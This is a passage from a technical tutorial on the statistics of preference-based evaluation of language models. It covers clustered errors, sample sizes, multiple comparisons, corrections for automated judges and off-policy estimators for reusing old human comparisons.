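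If raters and pairs both recur, evaluators can calculate this variance once with labels grouped by rater and once with labels grouped by pair, add the two results, and subtract the ordinary variance, which both include. This requires knowing which rater gave each label, so evaluators should keep anonymous rater identifiers.

A two-way bootstrap does a similar job by resampling:

1. Draw N pairs with replacement from the N pairs in the study.
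2. Separately, draw R raters with replacement from the R raters.
3. Give each label a weight equal to the number of times its pair was drawn times the number of times its rater was drawn, and compute the weighted average.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Art Owen described this in 2007 as the pigeonhole bootstrap. It somewhat overestimates the standard error. Each of the two counts has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so their product has a variance of about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the method counts the last term in the variance formula roughly three times. In the example with 200 pairs and 20 raters, the standard error is a little over 20% too large. If each pair has only one label, it is better to resample only the raters and keep each rater's labels together.

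*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of clustered labels. In the study, 283 people each chatted with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns and chose a response at every turn. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, so later choices depended on earlier ones. Suh and colleagues therefore resampled whole conversations instead of turns. One of their trained assistants won 58.1% of the time against the untrained version (interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and another won 50.6% (interval 46.5% to 54.9%).

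Each pair of assistants had at least 450 choices, and 450 independent binary labels would give an interval of about ±4.6 points. The reported intervals are slightly narrower despite the clustering, presumably because ties reduce the variance and some people chatted for more than five turns.

Clustering can have a much larger effect. Chandrahas cites a 2024 paper by Evan Miller in which correct standard errors for language model benchmarks were sometimes more than three times the usual ones.

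### Why some studies recommend many raters per item

Several recent studies recommend far more than one rater per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on seven datasets, including social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. They compared a model that matched the human ratings with a slightly worse one. On one measure, mean absolute error, the difference was significant only with at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. For a fixed total number of ratings, using up to 100 raters per item could be better than using more items with fewer raters each.

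Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, did the same for categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They used five sets of ratings from four sources:

- Toxicity, with 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters;
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety;
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness;
- Jobs, with 2,000 tweets about work and five raters per tweet, from which they used two questions.

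For each set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the simulated models apart on at least one measure. The smallest design that was enough almost always had more than ten raters per item.

These results are consistent with the variance formula because the studies estimate a different quantity, which is how closely a model's ratings match the distribution of human ratings on each item. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic, and one model correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 90%. With a single human rating, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. The correct model's average error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the other model's is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The worse model appears to be better, and adding more comments of the same kind won't change that. With 100 ratings of the comment, the correct model's average error falls to about 0.04.

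The problem arises because absolute errors can't cancel each other out. A win rate is an average of labels, so one rater's unusual choice on one pair can cancel another's on a different pair, and computing it doesn't require knowing q for any particular pair.

The studies found that the best design depends on the measure. Homan and colleagues found that more items and fewer raters worked better when they counted the items on which one model came closer to the human ratings than the other. They call this measure "Wins", but it isn't a preference win rate, because nobody compares the two models' answers. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for measuring how often a model matches the majority vote, and more raters for measuring the range of opinion.

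These studies simulated each item's ratings independently, as if no rater judged more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real ratings from the DICES, Toxicity and D3code datasets. All 123 DICES raters judged every conversation, so the study could compare two kinds of bootstrap on that dataset. One resampled conversations and raters independently, as in the two-way bootstrap above. The other drew new raters separately for each conversation, which ignores raters' consistent leanings.

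With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when raters kept their identity across conversations and 0.019 when they didn't. With 1,000 ratings, the p-values for mean absolute error were 0.032 and 0.020, respectively.

In the Toxicity dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when it was mean absolute error. As in the example with 20 raters, ignoring repeated raters makes a result look more certain than it is.

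Accounting for raters also increased the best number of raters per item, from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. The exact numbers are uncertain, because each is the best of about fifteen values tried in simulations. One reason for the increase on DICES is that everyone rates every conversation in the two-way design, so including more people requires more ratings per conversation. With 1,000 ratings, 100 raters per item means 100 people and ten conversations.

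An evaluator can instead recruit 100 people and give each of them ten different pairs. This reduces the effect of each rater's leanings without repeating any prompts. For estimating a win rate, the best default is still to use many raters and assign one to each pair, with a second rater on some pairs to measure agreement.

### How many labels to collect

Before starting, the evaluator should decide how small a difference the study needs to detect. The power of a study is the probability that it finds a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. For independent binary labels and a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power requires

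n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²,

which is close to 1.96/(p − 0.5)².

| True win rate | Labels for 80% power | Labels for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 190 | 260 |
| 0.55 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 0.52 | 4,900 | 6,570 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of labels needed. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses nearly the same formula for 90% power, 2.63/(p − 0.5)², and applies it to data from Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes for one side or the other, 17.6% had a win rate between 0.40 and 0.60. Such close pairs made up 14.2% of comparisons in a dataset of image preferences and 41% in one of code preferences. A study of a few hundred labels will often fail to find a real difference between such models, and Lee rightly warns against treating that failure as evidence that they are equal. An interval for the win rate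 is more informative, because one from 0.49 to 0.51 shows that the models are nearly equal, while one from 0.42 to 0.58 is too wide to show whether they are.

Lee suggests running a pilot study of 30 to 100 labels, then calculating the sample size from the pilot's win rate. In one example, a pilot with 50 labels gives a win rate of 0.56, so the full study needs 731 labels. But the interval around that pilot estimate runs from 0.42 to 0.70. A pilot of this size can reveal confusing instructions, but it is too small to set the sample size. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest win rate that would change a decision, such as the rate at which a company would switch models.

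The formula gives the number of comparisons with a winner, so ties increase the total needed. At a tie rate of 35%, getting 780 labels with a winner takes about 1,200 comparisons. Scoring ties as one half requires about the same total, because it lowers the variance but also moves the win rate towards one half.

Clustering also raises the number of labels needed. To detect 0.55 with 80% power, the standard error must be about 0.018. With the leanings assumed earlier, this requires at least 32 raters, however many pairs each one judges, so 20 are too few. With 100 raters, about 1,090 labels are enough, or about 11 each.

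Concentrating labels on certain prompts could help. Lee proves that when the differences between two models are spread over many types of prompt, no way of distributing the labels does much better than following the prompts' natural frequencies. If a few types show most of the difference, a first round of labels can find them and a second can concentrate on them. However, Lee's analysis uses the squared difference for each type, which can be large even when the overall win rate is exactly one half. To get the win rate, an evaluator who uses this method must reweight the types by their natural frequencies.

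Lee also recommends small, curated benchmarks for detecting minor improvements, arguing that they produce larger differences. The evidence for this is mixed. In Lee's figures, the median difference from 0.5 is 0.285 on the curated benchmark MT-bench and 0.321 on Chatbot Arena, though the model pairs were not the same. Changing the prompts also changes the win rate being estimated.

### Repeated looks and multiple comparisons

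These calculations assume that the evaluator chooses n in advance and tests once. If two models are equal and the evaluator tests after every 200 labels up to 1,000, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten evenly spaced tests it is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps collecting labels and testing indefinitely. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the winner's score, because the study is more likely to stop when that score is high by chance.

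An evaluator who wants the option of stopping early can plan, for example, to test the results five times and stop if the p-value is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. This rule, from the statistician Stuart Pocock, increases the maximum number of labels by about 23%, so a study to detect 0.55 would need up to 960, but it can stop sooner if the difference is large. A public site that never stops collecting votes needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are wider than ordinary confidence intervals but remain valid however often someone looks.

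Running many tests causes a similar problem. If two equal models are compared in 20 independent tests at the 5% level, one for each category of prompt, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first test is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and the procedure stops there.

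The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's method and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits an exploratory search for categories worth testing again, while Holm's method is better when a single false claim would have serious consequences.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and all three would have been significant in a simple test without correction. The analysis treats the models' results as independent because their answers to individual questions were not public. Comparing the models question by question would be a more sensitive test, and some of these gaps might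 then be significant.

### Adding an automated judge

An automated judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but its choices may differ systematically from people's, so results based on its scores alone can look precise and be wrong. With 10,000 judged pairs, the standard error of the win rate is 0.005. If the judge picks one model 2 percentage points more often than people do, two models that people like equally will appear to differ by four standard errors.

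Arawjo found in simulations that, for many numerical measures of agreement, false positives were most common when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly. A likely reason is that such a judge has little random error, so even a small bias becomes significant. High agreement is therefore not enough to justify replacing human labels with a judge's.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses human labels to correct the judge. The judge scores both a large set of pairs and a smaller set that people have also labelled. Write J for a judge's label and L for a person's. The plain version is

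p̂ = (average J on the large set) + (average of L − J on the human-labelled set).

The second term estimates the judge's bias. Suppose the judge gives a model an average score of 0.58 on 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge gives it 0.57 and people give it 0.50. The estimated bias is 0.07, so the corrected estimate is 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51. The corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the judge's expected score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

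With n human labels and M pairs that only the judge has seen, its variance is

Var(J)/M + Var(L − J)/n.

Suppose there are 500 human labels and 10,000 judged pairs, p is near one half, and the judge agrees with a human label 80% of the time, with mistakes that favour neither model. The difference L − J is then 0 in 80% of cases and 1 or −1 in the rest, so its variance is 0.2. The variance of the estimate is 0.25/10,000 + 0.2/500 = 0.000425. About 590 human labels alone would give the same variance, so using the judge improves precision only as much as adding about 90 human labels.

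A tuned version relies on the judge less:

p̂ = (average L) + λ × (average J on the large set − average J on the human-labelled set).

The plain version has λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. If r is the correlation between J and L, the best λ gives a variance of

(Var(L)/n) × (1 − r²/(1 + n/M)).

At 80% agreement, r is 0.6 and the best λ is 0.57. The variance falls to 0.00033, about what 760 human labels alone would give. The table gives the equivalent number of human labels for other levels of agreement, again with 500 human labels and 10,000 judged pairs.

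| Agreement with a human label | r² | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 400 | 590 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 590 | 760 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1,110 | 1,280 |

At 70% agreement, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when r² is at least 0.4 (about 82% agreement in this setting) and too poor to use when r² is below 0.2 (about 72%). A judge with 80% agreement falls just short of the first threshold, but 260 extra labels may still be worth having if the judge is cheap.

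Judging an unlimited number of pairs would raise the value of the tuned correction at 80% agreement only from 760 labels to 780. The main limit is how well the judge predicts a single person's choice, which is restricted by disagreement between people. The judge's choice depends only on the pair, not on the rater, so r² is at most Var(q)/(p(1 − p)). In the earlier example with Var(q) = 0.04, that is 0.16, and even a perfect judge would increase the value of the human labels by less than 20%. Agreement of 80% would be impossible there, because the majority choice would match a random rater at most about 71% of the time.

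Adding more judges also helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another, then measured how well their combined answers matched the distribution of human answers. On three sets of questions, the panel did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people per question. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The questions were not about preferences, so the exact figures may not carry over.

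The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The human-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same distribution as the others. If people label only short responses, their labels don't show how the judge treats long ones.
- Nobody has trained the judge, or adjusted its instructions, using the human labels that now correct it. Otherwise its errors on those pairs will look smaller than they are elsewhere.
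- The human labels are independent, or the evaluator uses clustered errors. The leanings of 20 raters would add 0.0005 to the variance, which is more than the 0.00033 that the tuned correction leaves, and the judge can't reduce this.
- There are enough human labels to estimate the bias and λ. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 and adjusts λ to make it more stable in small samples.

The method also assumes the human labels are correct. If raters favour whichever response is on the left and the evaluator hasn't randomised the order, the corrected estimate will contain the same bias.

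## Evaluating a new model from old comparisons

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 labelled comparisons between responses from one model, and the developer then trains a new version. Collecting new labels takes time and money, so the evaluator wants to use the existing ones to estimate how well the new model does. This is called off-policy evaluation, because the raters saw responses from the old model (the behaviour policy μ), not the new one (the evaluated policy π).

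*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the expected preference for π over μ from such data. The paper's larger aim is to train models, but the first half of its method is for evaluation. The data come from the procedure that Azar and colleagues describe, in which μ generates both responses, y₁ and y₂, and the label L is 1 if the rater prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. The average label is then always one half, so we learn about π only from which responses won.

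### The direct method

The direct method fits a function g(y, y') that predicts the preference probability p*(y ≻ y'|x), for example with a Bradley-Terry model. The evaluator then has π write new responses y to the old prompts and averages the predicted probability that they beat the old responses:

direct estimate = average of ½[ g(y, y₁) + g(y, y₂) ].

This only requires access to π's output, but no rater sees that output, so the estimate is only as accurate as g. In the earlier career example, π scores 0.56 against μ, and 70% of raters prefer the short list (a) to the five paragraphs (b). If g predicts 60% instead of 70%, the direct estimate is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53.

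Errors like this are likely when π writes differently from μ, because g learned from μ's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with the same problem in training. It reweights the old comparisons so that they resemble comparisons between the current policy's responses, and refits the reward model after each update.

### Importance weighting

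Reweighting can also replace the fitted model altogether. The importance weight of a response is

w(y) = π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

which is 2 if π is twice as likely as μ to write y. Writing w₁ and w₂ for the weights of y₁ and y₂, the estimate is

importance-weighted estimate = average of ½[ w₁L + w₂(1 − L) ].

Only the winner's weight survives in each comparison, so this is half the average weight of the winning responses.

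To see why it works, take the first term for a single prompt. Its expected value is

Σ μ(y₁) μ(y₂) × [π(y₁)/μ(y₁)] × p*(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Σ π(y₁) μ(y₂) p*(y₁ ≻ y₂),

where the sums run over all pairs of responses. The μ(y₁) cancels, and what remains is the expected preference for π over μ. The second term has the same expected value, because it is the same calculation with the names of the two responses swapped.

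In the career example, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the short list and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the five paragraphs. The short list wins 60% of the old comparisons, which is the 25% where both responses are short lists plus 70% of the 50% with one of each. The estimate is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is correct.

Old comparisons can be more informative than new ones. Let M be the mean squared weight of μ's responses. If raters' preferences are close to even, one old comparison contributes a variance of about (M − 1)/4, while one new label has a variance of about 1/4. Old comparisons are therefore more informative than the same number of new ones when M is below 2. If π and μ are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly one half, with no error. In the career example, M is 1.36, and the standard error is 0.009 with 1,000 old comparisons and 0.011 with 1,000 new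 ones, if identical texts count as ties.

### The doubly robust estimator

Xu and colleagues combine the two methods. They start from the direct estimate and use the old labels to correct it:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + average of ½(w₁ − w₂)[ L − g(y₁, y₂) ].

The term in square brackets is g's error on a comparison whose outcome we know. The structure resembles prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct an automated judge, except that the weights here adjust for the change of model.

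The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either g or the weights are correct.

If g is right, L equals g(y₁, y₂) on average for every pair of responses, so the correction averages zero with any weights. The direct estimate is already correct.

Suppose the weights are right, and let d(y, y') = p*(y ≻ y'|x) − g(y, y') be the error of g. By the same cancellation as before, the average of w₁d(y₁, y₂) equals the average of d(y, y') when y comes from π and y' from μ. This average, D, is the amount by which the direct estimate is too low. The average of w₂d(y₁, y₂) is −D, because the response from π is now second and d changes sign when the responses swap places. The correction therefore averages ½(D + D) = D, which removes the direct method's error.

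We can see this in the career example by giving g the wrong value of 0.6 and by computing the weights from a wrong behaviour policy, (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0.5, 0.5):

| | Direct | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| g wrong | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weights wrong | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Both wrong | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The last row is an example of a more general result. Xu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most proportional to the error in g times the relative error in the estimate of μ, so the bias is much smaller than either error when both are small. They also prove that the estimator has the lowest possible mean squared error in large samples if both errors shrink quickly enough, for example faster than n^(−1/4) each. These results assume that the importance weights have an upper limit, and the constant of proportionality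 grows with that limit.

### A condition on the fitted model

The proof for the second case assumed that d changes sign when the responses swap places. This requires g(y, y') + g(y', y) = 1, which holds for the true preference probability. If the two values add up to s on average, the doubly robust estimate is off by (s − 1)/2 even with perfect weights.

Xu and colleagues correctly remark that their estimator reduces to the direct method when the weights are zero. They also say it reduces to importance weighting when g is zero, but a g that is always zero has s = 0, which shifts the expected estimate down by one half, from 0.56 to 0.06 in the career example. The neutral choice is g = ½, which gives the importance-weighted estimate plus a term, ½ − (w₁ + w₂)/4, that averages zero. Adding this term halves the variance in the career example.

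Their remark does hold for ordinary bandits. It also holds when the old comparisons are between two different models, A and B, and we want the expected preference for π over B. In that case, only A's response needs a weight, w = π/A. The estimate is the average of g(y, y_B) + w(y_A)[L − g(y_A, y_B)], where y is again a new response from π. Setting g to zero gives the plain importance-weighted estimate, and g doesn't have to sum to one.

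When both responses come from μ, the condition matters in practice because an automated judge may favour whichever response is shown first. If the judge adds 0.05 to the first response's probability, s is 1.1 and the estimate is 0.05 too high. Running the judge in both orders and using ½[g(y, y') + 1 − g(y', y)] corrects this.

### Overlap

Importance weighting can only use responses that μ might have written. Suppose the new policy asks the user a question 20% of the time, which the old one never did, and otherwise writes the short list and the five paragraphs in the same proportions as before. The old comparisons determine how much the other 80% of its responses contribute to its score, which is 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448. Its questions might lose every comparison or win every one, so its true score could be anywhere from 0.448 to 0.648, no matter how many labels we collect on the old policy's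 responses.

Complete gaps are common in language models because many sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. If the old model sampled only from its 50 most likely tokens at each step, it could never have written a response in which any token ranked below the top 50 at its step.

Even without gaps, long responses are a problem because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences multiply. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training with data from another policy, points out that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length.

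Suppose the mean squared weight M grows by 1% per token. This happens if μ chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 50% each while π uses 55% and 45%, or if μ uses 90% and 10% while π uses 93% and 7%. Despite these small differences, after 500 tokens M is 1.01^500, or about 145. By the variance formula above, 10,000 old comparisons are then worth about 70 new labels. Detecting a true win rate of 0.55 with 80% power takes about 780 new labels, or roughly 112,000 old comparisons. At this rate of growth, old comparisons are worth more than new ones only for responses of up to about 70 tokens.

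In the 50-50 version of this example, half of the old responses have a weight below 0.08, and about 2% of all the responses carry more than half of the total weight. The estimate therefore depends on a few comparisons, which may be missing from a small sample. If they are, an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow, and so will a bootstrap interval, because it resamples only the comparisons in the data.

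The doubly robust estimator has the same problem. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that if nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction is also close to zero and the estimate keeps the direct method's error. The weights must average 1 in the long run, so rare samples contain very large weights, which makes the variance high as well.

An evaluator can check overlap before relying on any labels. The weights of the old responses should average close to 1, and an average of 0.6 means that important responses are missing or that the probabilities are wrong. The evaluator can also generate new responses from π and compute their weights. In the 500-token example, half of these weights would be above 12, which is a clear warning of poor overlap even if none of the old responses has a large weight.

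### Clipping and coarser choices

The usual remedy for large weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. This reduces the variance but adds bias. If we clip the weights in the career example at 1.2, they average 0.8 instead of 1. The importance-weighted estimate then falls from 0.56 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the better policy appears to be worse.

Dividing by that average, which is called self-normalisation, gives a much better estimate of 0.55. This is the correct score for a policy that writes the short list 75% of the time instead of 80%. In the doubly robust estimator, clipping pulls the result towards the direct estimate, so the quality of g matters more.

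No single limit suits every purpose. Xu and colleagues clip the weights at 100 in their evaluation experiment when they know the behaviour policy, and at 40 when they deliberately use the wrong one. In training, they keep them between 0.04 and 2.5. An evaluator should report results for several limits, because an estimate that changes a lot between them depends mainly on the choice of limit.

Another option is to use the average ratio per token, which stops the weights from growing with length. But *VESPO* notes that two responses with the same average and different lengths then get the same weight, although their true weights differ. This may be acceptable in training, where the aim is a stable update, but the result no longer estimates the expected preference.

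Evaluating a simpler decision is a sounder way to get smaller weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats a health-coaching chatbot's choice of tool and style at each turn as the action, instead of the whole text. With so few options, overlap is much better, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the limit of 50. The pilot covered only 23 sessions and did not estimate a pairwise preference. The approach is suited to testing changes in when a chatbot uses a certain style, but it can't evaluate a new model that writes differently within each style.

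### Unknown policies, new prompts and new raters

Computing importance weights requires the probability that μ gave each old response under the sampling settings used at the time. Many providers of commercial models don't release these probabilities. When μ is unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest substituting a similar available model or fine-tuning a model on the old responses to imitate μ. Either way, small errors in the token probabilities multiply over the length of the response, just as real differences between policies do. *VESPO* mentions that even the same model can be a slightly different policy when it runs on different software.

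If the old responses come from a known mixture of models, the denominator of the weight is the sum of each model's probability times its share of the mixture. Using a mixture can improve overlap. For example, if π generated 10% of the old responses, no weight can exceed 10.

The derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent draws, which public arenas violate by always pairing two different models. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of A with B, that A wins 60% of them, and that the two models never write the same text. Relative to the half-and-half mixture, A's responses have weight 2 and B's have weight 0, so the estimate for A is 0.60. This is A's score against B, but the formula is supposed to give A's score against the mixture, which is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55.

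Importance weights also don't correct for changes in the prompts or raters. If coding prompts have gone from 30% to 50% of the total, the evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the contribution of each coding comparison by 5/3 and every other contribution by 5/7. The same method can adjust for a different mix of rater groups. It works only for differences that someone recorded, and the coding adjustment also requires that people still ask the same kinds of coding questions.

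Reweighting can't correct the estimate if raters' preferences have changed. If the share of people who prefer the short list has fallen from 70% to 50%, the policy's true score is now 0.50, but the estimate from the old labels is still 0.56. Double robustness doesn't protect against this, because even a model that fits the old labels perfectly predicts the old preferences. The simplest check is to have current raters judge a random sample of the old pairs again and see whether the estimate changes.

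Everything above estimates the preference for π over the old policy. Comparing two new policies with each other requires weighting both responses in every old comparison and multiplying the two weights. The mean squared weights also multiply, so two models that each have M = 145 would have a combined mean squared weight of about 21,000.

### Whether a policy ranks its own responses well

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) also reuses old human judgements but estimates a different quantity. A policy generates a ranked list of K different responses to a prompt, and a person puts the list in their own order. The policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the person's favourite.

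This value compares responses from the same policy, so it is not a win rate against another model, even when K is 2. In the career example, π puts the short list first 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, compared with an expected preference of 0.56. The two measures can also disagree about which model is better. For example, one model might have two equally excellent answers and give each half the time, while another gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time and a terrible one otherwise. The first model's value is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.9, although raters would prefer either of the excellent answers to anything the second model writes. Bhargava and colleagues' value is useful for checking whether a policy's probabilities match people's preferences, but it shouldn't be the basis for choosing which of two models to release.

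Their main technical idea reduces the variance of the weights. Ordinary importance weighting would use the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the list in its exact order. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's favourite depends only on which responses are in the list, so they use the ratio of the probabilities of the set and multiply it by the probability that π would have put the person's favourite first.

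With only two possible responses, the set is always the same, so its ratio is always 1. The estimate is then the average probability that π gives to the favourite, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The ordinary method also gives 0.62 on average, but its variance is about seven times as large. The improvement depends on the order of the responses not affecting which one people prefer.

Bhargava and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with seven possible responses to each prompt, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways. They evaluated five policies in each of 50 runs, with 3,000 logged lists by default. When the fitted model had the right form, the doubly robust version of the set-based method had the lowest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust method. When they added noise to the fitted model's inputs, the direct method became worse than the importance-weighted ones, while the doubly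 robust methods were less affected.

They then used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. They took Phi3 as the old policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3, ranging from all Phi3 to all Llama3. Ordinary importance weighting was the least accurate method for every list length. Set-based weighting was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses. For pairs, the direct method did well because most true values were close to 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.5 was hard to beat.

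These results don't show that the method works for free text. Phi3 and Llama3 generated no text in the experiment, which used only the probabilities they assigned to the seven existing responses, rescaled to add up to one. The overlap problem is mild with seven possible responses, but a model generating free text has vastly more.

### Tests on generated text

Xu and colleagues tested their estimators on text that language models generated. They fine-tuned a small model with 125 million parameters on 25,000 film reviews and had it write two completions from the first five words of a review. They simulated the rater with a sentiment classifier, preferring positive reviews according to a Bradley-Terry model. They then used these labels to train a second model. Its true expected preference over the first was 0.681, based on one completion from each model for 25,000 other prompts.

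The doubly robust estimate was computed 500 times for each combination of a right or wrong g and a right or wrong behaviour policy. The wrong g was a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong behaviour policy was the original model before fine-tuning. With both wrong, the error was much larger than in the other three cases and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. With either one right, the error fell substantially as the sample grew, and with both right, it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

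This confirms the theory under favourable conditions. Further training the behaviour policy produced the evaluated model, so the two were probably similar, and the experimenters knew the true preference function. The wrong g was also fairly harmless, because random numbers between 0 and 1 average one half, which is the neutral choice. A fitted model is more likely to be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by overrating long responses.

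In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported a more realistic test that used human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They withheld the human labels for one model, estimated its win rate against a pool of opponents from labels on other models' responses, and compared the estimate with the actual labels. Because they had no token probabilities, they trained a classifier to tell old responses from new ones and derived importance weights from it.

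OTROPE avoids probability ratios. It represents each comparison's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then uses optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the lowest total distance. In the method's simplest form, each new comparison's share of the weight goes to the most similar old one, so an old comparison that is the closest match for 3 out of 100 new ones gets a weight of 3%. The estimate is the average score that automated judges give the new responses, plus the weighted average of the judges' errors on the old ones.

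The table gives the average absolute error over ten repetitions, with a weighted combination of small language models as the judge. The last column is a rough calculation of how many independent new labels would give the same average error when the win rate is near one half.

| Evaluated policy | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust | OTROPE | New labels as accurate as OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
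| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 1,590 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 32 |

Importance weighting had errors of 26 to 41 percentage points, too large to be useful. OTROPE was the most accurate method in every row, and was also more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, used alone as a judge (errors of 15.3 to 22.8 percentage points). But in three of the four rows, fewer than 70 new labels would have been as accurate. The GPT-4 estimate used 1,600 old labels, so one new label was as informative as about 24 old ones.

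OTROPE's advantage over the doubly robust estimator also depends on the embedding. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their embedding with a simple one based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 fell from 0.088 to 0.023, compared with 0.013 for OTROPE. With majority voting among the judges, the doubly robust estimator had a slightly lower error for GPT-4 than OTROPE, 0.105 against 0.114.

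OTROPE requires overlap in meaning instead of exact wording. It also assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar texts. This assumption is plausible for style but less so for accuracy. Two solutions to a maths problem can have almost the same embedding even if one has a wrong digit in the answer, and a judge may miss that digit.

Similar texts also become harder to find as responses vary in more ways. In Xiang and colleagues' guarantee, the part of the error that depends on the number of old labels, n, shrinks like n^(−1/k), where k is roughly the number of independent ways the embeddings vary. With k = 10, halving that part takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many labels. The guarantee describes a bad case, so real errors may fall faster.

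### When to reuse old labels

Reusing old labels in place of new ones is defensible if:

- the evaluator knows the probabilities of the old responses under both policies, with the sampling settings that were in use;
- the weights average close to 1, and the number of old comparisons divided by M − 1 is at least the number of new labels the study would need;
- the prompts and raters are still representative, or the evaluator can reweight them by recorded characteristics;
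- the estimate stays about the same with different clipping limits, and the doubly robust and direct estimates are close.

Small updates to a model that writes short responses can meet these conditions. A new model from another developer, or one that writes long responses, almost certainly won't, so the evaluator should collect new labels. For a decision such as replacing the model that customers use, it's sensible to collect at least some new labels in any case, since a few hundred usually cost much less than a wrong choice.

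An evaluator can still use the old labels to train an automated judge for prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's estimate with a few hundred new human labels on the new model's responses. This method needs no importance weights, and differences between the old and new raters, prompts or responses only widen the confidence interval.

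## Ranking more than two models

A comparison of two models always produces an order, unless they tie exactly. With three or more models, the win rates may not produce an order, even if the evaluator knows them exactly and they come from a single rater whose preferences never change.

### Circles among policies

Suppose that one rater judges responses to a single prompt by their quality, measured as a number, and always picks the higher one. Three policies each draw one of three responses with equal chance:

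- A draws from {2, 4, 9};
- B draws from {1, 6, 8};
- C draws from {3, 5, 7}.

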